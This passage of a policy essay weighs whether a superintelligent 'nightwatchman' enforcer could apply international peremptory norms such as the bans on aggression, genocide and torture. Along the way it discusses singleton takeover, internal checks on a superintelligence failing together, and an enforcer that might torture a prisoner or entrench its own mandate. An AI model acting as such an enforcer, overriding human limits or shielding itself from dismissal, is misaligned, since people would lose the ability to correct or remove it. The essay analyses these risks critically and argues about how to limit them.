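Other proposals for a short list of AI prohibitions don't involve a single enforcer. In September 2025, more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures called on governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. The campaign's examples included letting AI systems launch nuclear weapons and building systems that can copy themselves without human authorisation. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, cites earlier limits on weapons of mass destruction and eugenics as precedents for limits on AI.

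The weapons treaties are probably a closer model for red lines than jus cogens. Red lines would start in treaties that a state could refuse to join, and they would mostly restrict what companies build. They would be agreed before the disaster they are meant to prevent. The torture convention suggests that states can agree on a prohibition without a world war first, but its negotiators could cite thousands of accounts of torture.

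In November 2026 the heads of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should willingly step aside for AI (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Meta's Alexandr Wang warned against a "handover" of society, and OpenAI's Sam Altman warned against losing "agency and control". Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that people should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for the sake of efficiency or security. Taken literally, this would rule out any enforcer that people could not dismiss, however short its list of prohibitions.

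### Vague words and certain enforcement

Suppose a large state sends its coastguard to stop every ship bound for a nearby island and calls this a customs inspection. The 1974 list of aggressive acts includes a blockade of ports but not a customs inspection. Today lawyers would argue for months while other governments decided how much risk to take. An enforcer would have to decide, probably within days, whether to let the inspections continue or disable the coastguard. Either decision might settle the island's future, because nobody could reverse it by force.

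Vague rules do limited harm when enforcement is weak, since a government that disagrees can carry on and perhaps face a court years later. When enforcement is nearly certain, whoever interprets the words has most of the power. The 2025 post suggests several interpreters:

- a standing group of people, AIs, or people with AI assistance, which would work like a court
- the enforcer itself, which would simulate a panel of people and adopt the agreement they would reach
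- the enforcer again, working out a fair bargain between the world powers in proportion to their strength

The last option would abandon the legal equality of states, which the International Law Commission's test for peremptory norms is at least meant to respect. A court would be more familiar, but judges can disagree even when they have the same evidence and years to study it, as they did when they split 9 to 6 over genocide in Myanmar. If a court controlled a minimal enforcer, a majority of that size could direct overwhelming force.

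The AI Futures Project would leave some definitions to AI. A comment under its *AI 2040 Plan A* (2026) quotes the plan as saying that finding the precise bounds of the bans on torture and slavery "might take non-trivial reflection by advanced ASI". The project replied that AIs might become good enough at philosophy to solve nearly all such problems, but conceded that getting them to that point may be very difficult. Although a superintelligence might well define torture better than diplomats did in 1984, governments would be consenting to a word whose meaning the enforcer would decide. The American memorandum of 2002 shows that a powerful interpreter can greatly narrow a prohibition without changing its text.

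A better solution is to enforce each rule only in clear cases and leave borderline ones to courts and diplomacy. The enforcer would stop an armoured invasion but not a disputed inspection. This would work for many cases, but it would show governments exactly how far they can go. Altman's data suggest that states already prefer small, quick seizures of land that the victim may not fight over. Forethought sees the same danger in a code that is too minimal, because rogue actors will find ways around its wording.

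### Acting before the crime

Courts rule on what people have already done. Even with the duty to prevent genocide, the International Court of Justice held in 2007 that a state is in breach only if genocide takes place. An enforcer after AGI has to stop prohibited acts before they happen, so it has to act on predictions, and predictions of rare events produce many false alarms.

Suppose, for illustration, that an enforcer reviews 10,000 suspicious situations, of which 10 are real preparations for an atrocity. It detects 95 percent of the real cases and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. On average it will intervene in 9.5 real cases and about 100 false ones, so only about 9 percent of its interventions will be justified. The table shows how this percentage changes if the enforcer raises fewer false alarms but detects the same share of real cases.

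| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Real cases caught | Share of interventions justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 100 | 9.5 | 9% |
| 0.1% | About 10 | 9.5 | 49% |
| 0.01% | About 1 | 9.5 | 90% |

A second check could produce much of this improvement. If another system with the same error rates had to confirm every alarm, about 90 percent of interventions would be justified, though the pair would miss one real case in ten. This assumes that the two systems make independent mistakes, and systems with similar training probably would not. Forethought describes a related problem with its nightwatchman probes. Identical probes could all share one bug, but using more designs makes it more likely that at least one is flawed.

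The harm from false alarms also depends on what the enforcer does. Warning a government that never planned to invade does almost no harm, and armies take weeks to assemble, so the Polish example is still fairly sound. Raiding a laboratory that turns out to be making vaccines does more harm. Enforcing some prohibitions takes little prediction. Slavery, for example, usually lasts for months or years, so an enforcer could investigate before acting.

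Genocide is the hardest to predict because it depends on intent, which judges struggle to establish even afterwards. Lie detection might help. *Plan A by AI 2040* reports that the AI Futures Project expects it to become reliable for people as well as AIs, and gives this roughly a 70 percent chance of happening in time. But to use it against genocide, an enforcer would have to be able to make ministers and generals answer questions, which is a large power for a body with a narrow mandate.

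Prevention also requires surveillance on a scale that no peremptory norm demands. According to the 2025 post, invasions should be easy to spot and bioterrorism harder, though manageable. Forethought thinks its nightwatchmen might have to monitor every large industrial facility and audit how people use computing power. It would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code.

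### Who has to obey

Peremptory norms mainly bind states, and none of the eight addresses a company or an AI system as such. A minimal enforcer would have to deal with companies, AI systems, and small groups capable of making a pathogen.

States could close much of this gap through national law. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires each party to make the banned activities a crime for people on its territory. That works as long as governments can control the firms and machines within their borders, which may be less certain after AGI.

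A more basic problem is that the norms on the list restrict conduct but don't authorize anyone to use force against violators. An enforcer needs that authority. The closest legal precedent for it is the Security Council's power to intervene, and the Council's record on atrocities is much less encouraging than the list.

An enforcer's actions depend on whether it treats the list as limits on its own conduct or as goals. Suppose people who plan to torture thousands hold a hidden pathogen, and the enforcer could locate it by torturing one prisoner. An enforcer with the goal of reducing torture would torture the prisoner. International law forbids a state to do this, for the same reason that one genocide cannot justify a counter-genocide. The legal model is better here, and anyone who copied the list would need to state separately what the enforcer itself may never do.

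It is also unclear who would answer for a violation by the enforcer. The International Law Commission extended peremptory norms to decisions of international organisations, but its conclusions do not mention machines. The states that built the enforcer would presumably be responsible while they could direct it, but there might be nobody responsible once they lost that ability.

### Changing the rules by breaking them

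International law sometimes changes because a state breaks a rule and others eventually accept it. In 1972 Iceland claimed exclusive fishing rights up to 50 nautical miles from its coast, and Britain sent warships to protect its trawlers. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1974 that Iceland could not exclude British boats on its own authority. Iceland claimed 200 miles the next year anyway. Britain gave way in 1976 and declared a 200-mile zone of its own in 1977. An enforcer of the old rule would have kept Iceland's patrol boats in port, and the change would have had to wait for a treaty.

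Jus cogens is meant to be harder to change than fishing law, and nobody wants slavery to return through breach and acquiescence. Closing that route to change is therefore an advantage for a core of prohibitions that everyone is right about. But people have been confident about bad rules too. The first rule in Forethought's code is to respect property, and in 1791 the law of France's colonies treated people as property. An enforcer of that law would have returned the rebels of Saint-Domingue to their owners. Forethought recognises the general danger and considers it good that no past government could lock in its laws indefinitely.

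Both nightwatchman proposals therefore include a way to amend the rules. The 2025 post would require a consensus of the major powers, and sensibly doesn't name them because the major powers may change. But this resembles the UN Charter's amendment rule, which has protected the veto. Forethought suggests that a vote by everyone could add a prohibition. This is more flexible, but it helps only those who have a vote, and the enslaved people of Saint-Domingue had none. If AI systems have interests that matter morally, they could also lack a vote.

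With a fixed term, the enforcer's mandate would lapse after, say, twenty years unless states renewed it, so one power could no longer preserve a bad rule by blocking its repeal. But one power could instead block renewal, and any state that expected the mandate to lapse would have a reason to prepare for war. Forethought does consider a time limit, but one that would come only after people have settled every star system they can reach.

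### Agreeing while able to refuse

States accepted jus cogens while they could still resist its misuse. France voted against the Vienna Convention and never joined it, and other governments made reservations to its clause on the International Court of Justice. As a last resort, a state could fight. Once an enforcer has overwhelming power, refusing to obey it achieves nothing.

Supporters can answer that, under the 2025 post's proposal, the major powers would negotiate the enforcer's duties before anyone builds it, and then check that the finished system matches the agreement. The United States and China could still refuse during the negotiations, so their consent would be about as meaningful as consent to any treaty.

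The consent of weaker states would be worth less, and the post's examples show why. The post says the powers might have to write in an exception for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which it calls sad but perhaps necessary. It also cites as encouraging the American founders' compromise on the slave trade, which stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves until 1808. The enslaved had no part in that compromise. The negotiators of the peremptory norms made similar omissions, but later courts and treaties could repair some of them. An enforcer that protected its own mandate might make such an omission permanent.

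On one view, the Taiwan exception would also conflict with jus cogens, because a treaty would be permitting a conquest. China would reply that Taiwan is part of its own territory, and most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state. The dispute would then be about self-determination, the norm that a minimal enforcer is least able to apply.

A comment under the post points to another difficulty with abolishing war, since states now bargain knowing that they can fight as a last resort. If an enforcer removes that option, the result of every later negotiation depends on what each side gets when talks fail. On Earth, the default could be present property rights, which favours whoever owns most. Unclaimed resources in space have no obvious default, so the founders might have to settle questions that the proposal was meant to postpone.

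Bad states face outside pressure that a bad singleton would not. Bostrom notes that a failing country can lose ground to rivals, be invaded, lose people to emigration, or copy a better model from abroad. Invasions ended mass killing in East Pakistan and Uganda, for example. None of this would work against a singleton that had gone wrong, unless it had deliberately preserved different societies within itself.

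Rost argues that internal checks would also weaken together. Courts, elections and the power to shut a system down normally fail separately, but against a superintelligence they all depend on people understanding what it is doing. International law is weak by comparison, but its institutions are separate enough that the International Court of Justice could rule on Myanmar when the Security Council would not act. Rost thinks better design could limit the authority's scope and keep it resilient, but he sees no design solution for domination, because people remain subject to an overwhelming power even if it never abuses them.

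Dividing the enforcer would preserve some ability to resist it. One option in the 2025 post is to have one system decide, another check that the decision is within the mandate, and a third carry it out. Another is to have an American and a Chinese enforcer watch each other's countries. The second option is closer to the conditions under which states accepted jus cogens, but it could recreate the rivalry that the enforcer was supposed to end.

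### Fitting the eight norms to a narrow mandate

Most of the eight norms have a core of cases that an enforcer could recognise without much moral or political judgment, and a larger set of cases that would require such judgment.

| Norm | What a narrow mandate could copy | Where it would need judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Aggression | Invasion, annexation, large-scale bombing | Small raids, self-defence, rescues |
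| Genocide | Mass killing of a group's members | Whether the killers intend to destroy the group |
| Crimes against humanity | Mass killing and deportation | Persecution, "other inhumane acts" |
| Basic rules of humanitarian law | Deliberate attacks on civilians | Whether civilian deaths are excessive for the military gain |
| Racial discrimination and apartheid | Laws that allot rights by race | Unequal treatment in work, housing and policing |
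| Slavery | Legal ownership and sale of people | Debt bondage, forced marriage |
| Torture | Systematic torture in prisons | How severe the pain is, and which punishments count |
| Self-determination | Little beyond the ban on conquest | Who is a people, what land it has, who speaks for it |

An enforcer would do better to prohibit killing large numbers of civilians, whatever the motive, than to copy the legal ban on genocide. That rule is easier to apply, and it would also protect the political groups that negotiators dropped from the Genocide Convention in 1948. Some governments would probably object for the same reasons as they did then.

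The bans on slavery and torture are short, but enforcing them reliably would mean watching private homes, workplaces and police cells everywhere, because much of both happens there. An enforcer could limit itself to slave markets and prisons that torture as a matter of policy, but it would then leave the protection of most of the 22 million people in forced marriages to their own governments.

Self-determination is the peremptory norm least suited to an enforcer with a minimal mandate, because applying it would mean deciding the political questions that such a mandate is supposed to leave to others. The enforcer would have to decide whether the English-speaking regions of Cameroon contain a people with a right to secede, who may vote on the future of Western Sahara, and whether a government under occupation can consent on behalf of its population.

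But leaving the norm out would not make the enforcer neutral. If it stops every invasion of a sovereign state, it must first decide which territories are states. If it also suppresses armed rebellion, it preserves today's borders, including those that colonial powers drew. If it allows rebellion but blocks outside help, governments with strong armies will usually win. Bangladesh became independent in 1971 through a rebellion and an Indian invasion, and each of these policies would have made that harder. The least bad option is probably to protect current borders against outside force, permit peaceful secession, and admit that this favours existing states.

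### Dangers that are not on the list

The eight norms overlap little with what people want an enforcer to do. The 2025 post covers invasion and genocide, and the AI Futures Project's space rules cover slavery and torture. Neither nightwatchman proposal lists racial discrimination, the law of war or self-determination among its prohibitions.

Most of the other duties concern dangers that jus cogens barely touches:

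- **Weapons.** The list omits weapons of mass destruction, whereas the 2025 post makes preventing large-scale bioterrorism one of the enforcer's central duties.
- **Rival superintelligences.** Both nightwatchman proposals treat them as a threat to the enforcer's own position, and would inspect or prevent them.
- **Claims to space.** The 2025 post would stop a country from buying up much of the universe before people understand what they are selling. A 1967 treaty already forbids states to claim territory in space, but nobody has clearly established that this rule is peremptory.
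- **Permanent tyranny.** AI could let a dictatorship last indefinitely. The post wants to prevent this, while international law has no peremptory norm that requires democracy.
- **Suffering on a vast scale.** Forethought would ban this even within a single star system. It is unclear how far the bans on torture and slavery would protect digital minds, if such minds can suffer.

An enforcer could hardly prevent permanent tyranny without judging governments, which is hard to do under a narrow mandate. The night watchman's mandate in the 2025 post starts with preventing invasions but soon extends to diplomacy, where it would also stop "underhanded negotiation tactics", such as a threat by the United States to draw pictures of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal. The enforcer would then have to separate extortion from hard bargaining. That kind of question divided states at Vienna, where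 they rejected a rule that economic pressure makes a treaty void.
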